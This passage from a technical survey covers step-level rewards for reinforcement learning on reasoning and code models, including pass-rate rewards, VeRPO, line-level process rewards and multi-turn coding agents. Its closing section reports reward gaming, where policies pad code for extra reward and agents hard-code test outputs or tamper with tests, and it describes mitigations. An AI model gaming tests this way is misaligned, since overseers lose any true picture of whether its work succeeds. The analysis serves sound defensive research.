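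The potential is 1 when the model is confident in a correct answer, −1 when it is confident in a wrong one, and 0 when it is not yet confident in any answer. Training gives extra credit to steps that raise the potential. Once the potential passes 0.9, later steps get less of the credit for the final result, which discourages excessive rechecking.

On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, this method averaged 63.9% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 62.7% for DAPO, and its responses were 17% shorter. On two other models, the accuracy gain was below one point and responses were 18% and 6% shorter, so the main benefit seems to be shorter responses. The method is not exact potential-based shaping, because it exponentiates the changes in the potential $\Phi$. As a result, a step that is equally likely to raise or lower $\Phi$ by the same amount earns more on average than a step that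 leaves $\Phi$ unchanged.

### How to run a pilot

The matched-compute study suggests a procedure for testing any step reward before committing to it:

1. **Fix two budgets in advance, one in generated tokens and one in GPU-hours.** Count continuations, probes and every sample that training discards. Dynamic sampling, which throws away groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong, lost 1.8 points in the study because the discarded answers used up part of the budget.
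2. **Tune the baseline first.** On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the learning rate improved plain GRPO by 1.9 points. The only intervention with a repeatable gain in the study was choosing prompts that the model would solve about half the time, which added 1.7 and 0.8 points on two models. Plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of it.
3. **Make the answer checker strict.** Some runs gradually stopped putting their final answers in the required box because the default checker also accepted unboxed ones. A strict checker prevented this without lowering accuracy.
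4. **Use several seeds, and confirm any gain on new ones.** Both methods should share seeds, so that each seed gives one paired difference. A gain on six seeds with Qwen3-1.7B disappeared on eighteen new ones. Even with 24 seeds, the 95% intervals for the critics were about ±0.5 to ±0.8 points, so a pilot with three seeds can detect only large effects.
5. **Shuffle the step scores as a control.** This keeps the sizes of the scores within each answer but removes the information about which step earned which. If the shuffled version does as well as the real one, the gain comes from something else, such as larger updates. Shuffling can itself change the size of the updates and the drift from the reference, so both need tracking.
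6. **Compare at the budget, not at each run's best checkpoint.** The result at equal updates is worth reporting too, since it shows whether the signal would be useful if it were cheaper.

A test that takes fewer resources than the pilot can rule out a bad reward but can't replace the pilot. The test compares each method's update with an independent estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. The Monte Carlo reward's contribution beyond reweighting whole answers had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with that estimate, and shuffling the scores lowered it to about zero. But a related test, used to predict final accuracy per token, overestimated it by 0.8 to 1.8 points for all five rewards tested.

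### Signs of an over-optimized step reward

Accuracy can fall without a rise in answer length, the symptom most people look for. In a separate experiment, the same researchers added the Monte Carlo reward to GRPO with different weights. At low weights, accuracy stayed within 3 points of plain GRPO. At a high weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, but answer length stayed within 1% of that in the low-weight runs.

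The warning signs were in entropy and drift from the initial policy. Entropy, which measures how spread out the model's token choices are, rose from 0.21 to 0.58, compared with 0.18 to 0.20 at low weight. Drift was about 30 times as large. The gradient test did not detect the problem, because its cosine stayed above 0.96 throughout. This experiment used ten times the learning rate of the main study, which may have made the collapse more likely.

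In Yin and colleagues' tests on chat models, sentence-level rewards made replies 21% longer than a whole-reply reward did. They raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 29.1% to 32.9% but lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 27.1% to 25.6%. A widening gap between the two rates suggests that length is inflating the raw one.

Scoring individual segments with a reward model trained on whole replies can also make replies much shorter. When the researchers tried this, the average reply shrank from 1,473 characters to 691, and the model performed worse than before training.

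Developers can test for some of these weaknesses before training by adding repeated or empty steps to good answers and checking whether the total reward goes up. Yin and colleagues looked at a reply about earthquakes that repeated its last sentence several times, and their segment model gave the repetitions consistently low rewards.

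## Code: what tests can and cannot tell the training

Tests can provide rewards for code without human labels or a learned reward model, but each result applies to a whole program rather than its individual lines. How much the model can learn from that result depends on whether it writes one program and stops, receives a score for each line, or runs the tests and tries again.

### One program, tested once

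A developer can reward a program only if it passes every test (the binary reward) or set the reward to the fraction of tests it passes. PPO and GRPO can use either reward, and DPO can train on pairs of programs with different scores.

Suppose a model writes four programs for one problem, and they pass 10, 9, 9 and 2 of its 10 tests. GRPO then assigns these advantages:

| Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage | Fraction passed | Advantage |
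|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +0.78 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.9 | +0.47 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.9 | +0.47 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −1.72 |

When the reward is the fraction of tests passed, training makes two wrong programs more likely, and together they receive more positive credit than the correct one. Not dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this, because both wrong programs still score above the group's average of 0.75.

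Reinforcing programs that pass only some of their tests could be useful. A program that only mishandles an empty list is one small edit away from a correct solution. But if a program passes nine tests with an approach that can never pass the tenth, reinforcing it trains the model in the wrong direction. Both programs pass the same fraction of tests, so a reward based on that fraction can't distinguish them.

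The fraction of tests passed is most attractive when no program passes them all, because it can still rank the programs, while the binary reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether this helps. They trained three models on about 3,500 programming problems, sampling 16 programs per problem, and changed only the reward. Besides GRPO, they used RLOO, which compares each program with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of 403 test problems that the models solved in a single attempt, and the percentage they solved at least once in 16 attempts:

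| Model and method | One attempt, binary | One attempt, fraction | 16 attempts, binary | 16 attempts, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| Same model, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The fraction sped up early learning with GRPO on the first model, but the lead disappeared as training continued. Li and colleagues conclude that it brings no reliable gain. With 16 attempts, it did slightly worse in every comparison, solving about seven to nine fewer problems.

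A lack of detail wasn't the reason, since 77.5% of the groups whose programs didn't all score the same contained at least three different fractions. The researchers then examined the effect of the updates on 392 problems for which none of the 16 programs passed every test. One small update based on the fractions barely changed the probability of a known correct solution. When they added a rewritten version of that solution to the group, the original's probability rose clearly.

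The rise is unsurprising, since training on a rewritten version of a program usually also makes the original more likely. The near-zero effect without the rewritten version is more informative, but another model wrote the known solution, so the update may have favored correct programs of a different kind.

The researchers also had a judge model separate near misses from dead ends, such as programs built on the wrong algorithm. In 57% of the problems, at least one dead end received positive credit while a near miss received negative credit. This figure depends heavily on the judge, since it was 23% when GPT-5.4 was given the same instructions.

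One of these problems was to compute, for each number in a grid, the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied the whole grid into an enormous integer and then divided by each number in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, so it scored higher than a program with a better approach but a logical error.

### Making the hard tests count

Partial credit can work better if it doesn't count every test equally. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary* that most tests are easy. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of programming problems, Qwen3-8B passed more than 90% of the tests over 80% of the time. The fraction of tests passed then mostly measures success on tests that the model has little left to learn from.

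Their method, VeRPO, gives test $j$ the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-2\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j)}$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the share of sampled programs that pass test $j$, and $\hat N(\rho_j)$ estimates how many tests have a similar pass rate. The numerator gives hard tests more weight. The denominator keeps a hundred easy tests from outweighing ten hard ones just because there are more of them.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

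| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction passed | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| VeRPO | 0.13 | 0.41 |

VeRPO adds the credit from these weighted tests to the credit for passing the whole suite. Suppose that, in the group of four programs, both near misses fail the same test and the weakest program passes only two tests, which the others also pass. The combined advantages are then about +1.22 for the correct program, −0.33 for each near miss and −0.55 for the weakest. The near misses lose probability, as with the binary reward, but less than the weakest program does.

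If no program passes the hardest test, that test adds nothing to any reward, and VeRPO goes back to favoring programs that pass more of the other tests. VeRPO therefore helps most when some programs in the group pass hard tests that others fail.

With Qwen3-8B and one attempt per problem, VeRPO beat GRPO with the binary reward by an average of 1.26 points over six benchmarks. With up to four attempts, the lead was 3.12 points. In the four-attempt setting, the researchers also tested parts of the method separately. The averages below cover five benchmarks, including the Codeforces contest problems:

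| Reward | Codeforces | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, binary | 31.6 | 51.5 |
| VeRPO's credit for passing the whole suite, without partial credit | 34.7 | 52.5 |
| Fraction passed alone | 29.4 | 50.7 |
| Whole-suite credit plus fraction passed | 35.8 | 53.1 |
| Whole-suite credit plus VeRPO's weighted tests | 40.4 | 55.0 |

These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues. In both studies the plain fraction was no better overall than the binary reward, and here it added only about half a point to the whole-suite credit. Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight, and switching from the fraction to the binary reward a third of the way through training. Neither change helped consistently, but neither corrected for the number of easy tests, and that correction seems to matter most in VeRPO.

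A version of VeRPO without partial credit achieved about 3 of the 9 points VeRPO gained on Codeforces. Unlike ordinary GRPO, this version does not divide by the standard deviation, and it slightly favors runs that succeed in fewer attempts.

The binary reward is still a sensible default for a model that gets only one attempt. The case for weighted partial credit is stronger when most groups provide no signal. In the four-attempt experiment, 60–70% of groups had identical binary rewards. VeRPO kept the share of groups without a signal below 25% for most of training and added only 0.1 seconds to each round.

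### A program scored line by line

Test results don't identify the line at fault, except in some crashes. A method that needs a score for each line can learn those scores from final results, sample different endings for the program, or change one line and rerun the tests.

*B-Coder* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) took the first approach, with a value for every token. The team used Q-learning because they wanted to reuse programs written by people and by earlier versions of the model. Q-learning can in principle learn from any collection of programs, while basic policy-gradient training needs fresh samples from the current policy. The only reward came at the end of the program: 1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for a crash and −1 for code that didn't compile.

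Standard Q-learning got steadily worse, even on its own training problems. The researchers therefore started from the raw scores $\ell(s,a)$ that a pretrained model already gives each possible next token:

$$Q(s,a) = \alpha\,\big[\ell(s,a) - \max_{a'} \ell(s,a')\big] + V(s)$$

Converting these Q-values back into probabilities, with $\alpha$ as the temperature, reproduces the original model, so training doesn't begin from random behavior. They first trained $V$ with the rest frozen. Then, to estimate the value of what would follow a token, they assumed the next token would be the original model's most likely choice. Standard Q-learning assumes the token with the highest estimated value instead, but these estimates are unreliable for text the data don't cover.

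On APPS, a benchmark with 5,000 test problems, B-Coder solved 2.30% with a single submission per problem, compared with a reported 2.20% for CodeRL, the best earlier reinforcement learning method. However, B-Coder used its own learned values to choose each submission from 256 programs. When Yu and colleagues used those values to choose among 256 CodeRL programs, CodeRL's score in their tests rose from 1.29% to 2.04%. With the same selection method, the gap is about a quarter of a percentage point, or 13 problems, so much of the benefit came from choosing among finished programs.

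In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) sampled endings instead. They cut a program after some line, had the model complete it up to 20 times, and accepted the opening if any completion passed all the tests. They used binary search to find where openings stopped being accepted. For a five-line program, they would check the first three lines, then the first four if the three were accepted. A 100-line program needs at most seven checks instead of 100.

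The search shares a weakness with Monte Carlo labels for math. If a good opening rarely leads to success, all 20 completions can fail, and the search then labels every later line as bad without checking it.

The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it in PPO in two ways: as an extra reward at the end of each line, and as the starting point for the critic. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved:

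| Use of the line scores | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 |
| Starting point for the critic | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 |
| Extra reward | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| Both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 |

Using the line scores only to initialize the critic produced most of the gain on LiveCodeBench. This is also safer because it leaves the reward unchanged and gives the model nothing new to exploit. On a second model, it had no effect on LiveCodeBench but helped on the other two benchmarks. The line scores improved responses longer than 100 tokens but made no difference to shorter ones or made them slightly worse.

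Selecting the reward model's training data mattered more than its quantity. On the second model, training the reward model on all the labels gave 26.9% on LiveCodeBench, worse than the 28.2% achieved without line scores. Training it only on failed programs with a usable opening gave 29.8%.

The policy also learned to exploit the line rewards. It could collect more rewards by writing extra lines, so Dai and colleagues divided each reward by the number of lines. They also labeled comments as neutral, because comments are easier to write than working code.

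Dividing by length reduces the incentive to pad programs but doesn't remove it. Suppose a 20-line program goes wrong at line 18, with labels of +1 before the mistake and −1 from there on. Its average label is 0.70. Adding 20 harmless but useless statements before the mistake raises the average to 0.85. The researchers limit the effect by multiplying this average by 0.25 for failed programs, so no failed program can receive as much reward as a correct one.

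In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) labeled individual lines of code without sampling endings. They started with a correct program and had a stronger model rewrite one line, changing either what it did or only how it was written. They then ran the tests with the other lines unchanged. They labeled the new line positive if the program still passed and negative if it failed.

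Testing a rewritten line inside a correct program shows whether the line works with that program's ending. One correct program for the pens problem multiplies boxes by pens per box in its first line and subtracts the pens given away in its second. If the rewritten first line does both calculations, the program subtracts twice and fails, although the new line would work as a one-line program.

In experiments by Ye and colleagues, PPO with line rewards raised the pass rate by 5.1% compared with whole-program rewards. They note that the two kinds of reward model learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring lines.

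The later conference version also reports an advantage for DPO when code training uses process supervision. Line changes suit DPO because the original line and a harmful rewrite form a step pair with the same preceding text, which cancels from the loss. A developer with such pairs can try DPO before training a critic, although one study on code is weak evidence that DPO will do better.

### An agent that runs tests between turns

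An agent that runs the tests and tries again gets a test result for each attempt. The model can read that result, training can use it as a reward, or a critic can use it to estimate how the run will end.

RLEF, from Gehring and colleagues, mainly does the first and learns one value per turn. Turn-level values can give credit to a failed attempt. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of eventually solving a problem. Its first program fails, but the error message reveals a misunderstanding, and the chance rises to 55%. The turn's advantage is the change, +0.15. If the program had only timed out and the chance had fallen to 25%, the advantage would have been −0.15. A score for the program alone can't distinguish these two failures.

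The padding problem returns if training rewards each attempt for the share of tests it passes and adds up the rewards. A model that passes 9 of 10 tests on each of three attempts and all 10 on the fourth would collect 3.7, while one that passes all 10 on its first attempt would collect 1. VeRPO avoids this because its partial credit affects only the attempt that earned it.

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that multi-turn coding doesn't need multi-step credit when every turn produces a complete new program. Whether that program is correct depends only on the problem, so a perfect programmer could write a correct one at any turn, whatever came before. They call this property one-step recoverability.

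*COBALT* (2026) states the condition as a bound on the advantage under the best policy:

$$-1 \le A^*(s,a) \le 0$$

The bound alone excludes very little. If a run ends with a reward of 1 or 0, both $Q^*$ and $V^*$ lie between 0 and 1, so no action can have an advantage below −1, even one that deletes a file the agent needs. The important assumption is that the best next action doesn't depend on the history.

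Training is much simpler when that assumption holds. Jain and colleagues collect attempts from all turns and train a verifier to predict which programs are correct. For each problem, they pick the program the verifier scores highest and train the model to write it from every recorded point in the conversation. They prove that the shortfall from the best policy grows linearly with the number of turns $T$, whereas it can grow with $T^2$ in tasks where mistakes are permanent.

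*COBALT* builds on the same argument and treats multi-turn coding as a contextual bandit. The context is a conversation from a recorded run and the action is the next program, so there is one decision per turn instead of one per conversation.

The experiments give mixed support. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within three turns, with the model always choosing its most likely next token:

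| Model and benchmark | Before training | Imitating successful runs | Jain and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, MBPP | 38.9 | 36.7 | 37.9 |
| Llama 1B, HumanEval | 29.3 | 33.5 | 35.4 |
| Llama 8B, MBPP | 58.9 | 57.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 8B, HumanEval | 60.4 | 59.8 | 57.9 |

The method beat imitation in three of four cases, but in two it did worse than the untrained model. These baselines don't include reinforcement learning with turn-level values, so the results don't show that such values are unnecessary.

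The argument is weakest in three situations. Unlike a perfect programmer, a real model doesn't already know the correct program and may need a failed attempt to learn what the problem requires, so its best next action does depend on what it has seen.

The argument also fails when actions change something outside the conversation. An agent that overwrites a configuration file at turn 5 can't repair the damage by writing a good function at turn 6. The argument doesn't fit work in a large repository either, because each turn usually makes one small edit, and whether that edit is right depends on the earlier ones. A bandit method is reasonable for contest problems where the agent writes a fresh program each turn, but in repository work it discards credit that the agent may need.

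### A critic that sees the test results

The KwaiKAT team at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, chose PPO for an agent of this second kind. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives three reasons.

Group comparison is difficult when the software splits one session into several training samples, which happens when it summarizes the history or hands part of the task to a second agent. A critic can also use information that the policy doesn't receive, and PPO can penalize one bad tool call without penalizing the whole run.

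During training, the critic can see the final reward, the test outcomes, which code the tests covered, how the patch changed and even later turns. Knowing the outcome makes its estimates less noisy. The team discards the critic after training, so the finished agent doesn't need this information.

Giving the critic the run's own test results can also remove the signal the policy needs. A critic given these results can predict 1 at every step of a run that will succeed and 0 at every step of a run that will fail. Every change in value is then zero, and so is the final reward minus the prediction, so neither good nor bad actions get any credit. Venkatraman and colleagues' condition on extra information therefore rules out the run's own test results but allows a reference patch.

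An imperfect critic leaves some training signal, and the team also rewards behavior during the run. The training reward rose steadily, and the model scored 65.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repository tasks, placing second among the five models the team compared. The report doesn't compare this method with GRPO or with a critic that lacks the test results, so the score doesn't show whether this critic helped. Until someone runs that comparison, giving the critic a reference solution is the better-supported choice.

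The team's rewards resemble VeRPO's in that partial credit supplements the all-tests reward instead of replacing it. An agent gets the main reward only if it passes the tests that the original bug made fail and keeps the previously passing tests working. Failed runs can earn smaller rewards for the fraction of tests passed and for finding the relevant files.

### Weak tests and reward gaming

Every method in this section learns to pass the tests it is given, even where those tests contain mistakes. A program that fails on 5% of possible inputs will pass ten randomly chosen tests 60% of the time, but a hundred tests only 0.6% of the time. In the TACO subset that Wang and colleagues used, problems had 104 tests on average, but about 11% of the problems had ten or fewer.

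MBPP, a common training set for code, has three tests per problem. Ye and colleagues found that some programs still passed after the stronger model had introduced an error, so their first labels marked faulty lines as correct. They added more tests before building the final dataset. Developers can check a test suite the same way, by adding errors to working programs. If many of the altered programs still pass, the suite is too weak to provide a reward.

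Finer credit doesn't prevent training from rewarding programs that cheat on the tests. If a program passes because one line returns the expected output for a known test, accurate credit will go to that line. A critic learns to predict passing, and DPO on pairs labeled by the same tests will train the model to favor the program that cheats.

Agents have more ways to cheat because they can edit files. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes runs that passed by hard-coding behavior or tampering with the tests. The team removes the repository's version history, which could reveal the original fix, and filters out runs that pass by taking shortcuts. It also scores how the agent explored the code, made its changes and checked them.

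Replacing the tests with a learned reward model can instead make training unstable. Wang and colleagues trained a model over several turns with rewards from AceCodeRM-7B, a reward model for code. The share of programs passing the real tests collapsed after about 190 updates, while training on test results remained stable.

Even good tests can give a wrong reward if the system that runs them is faulty. The KwaiKAT team audited early runs and found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the test environment rather than the agent. Incorrect environment settings alone corrupted the test result on 6–7% of samples, in effect reversing the reward.

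Wrong verdicts do more damage when success is rare. Suppose an agent solves 10% of its tasks and the system reverses 7% of all verdicts at random. Of every 1,000 runs, 93 successes are rewarded correctly and 63 failures are rewarded by mistake, so about 40% of the positive rewards are false. The team had first blamed its reinforcement learning algorithm for slow progress and crashes. After it repaired the environment, the overall error rate fell below 2% and training collapsed about a tenth as often. Anyone about to replace GRPO with a critic on a coding task should first rerun a sample of finished programs and check that the verdicts stay the same.
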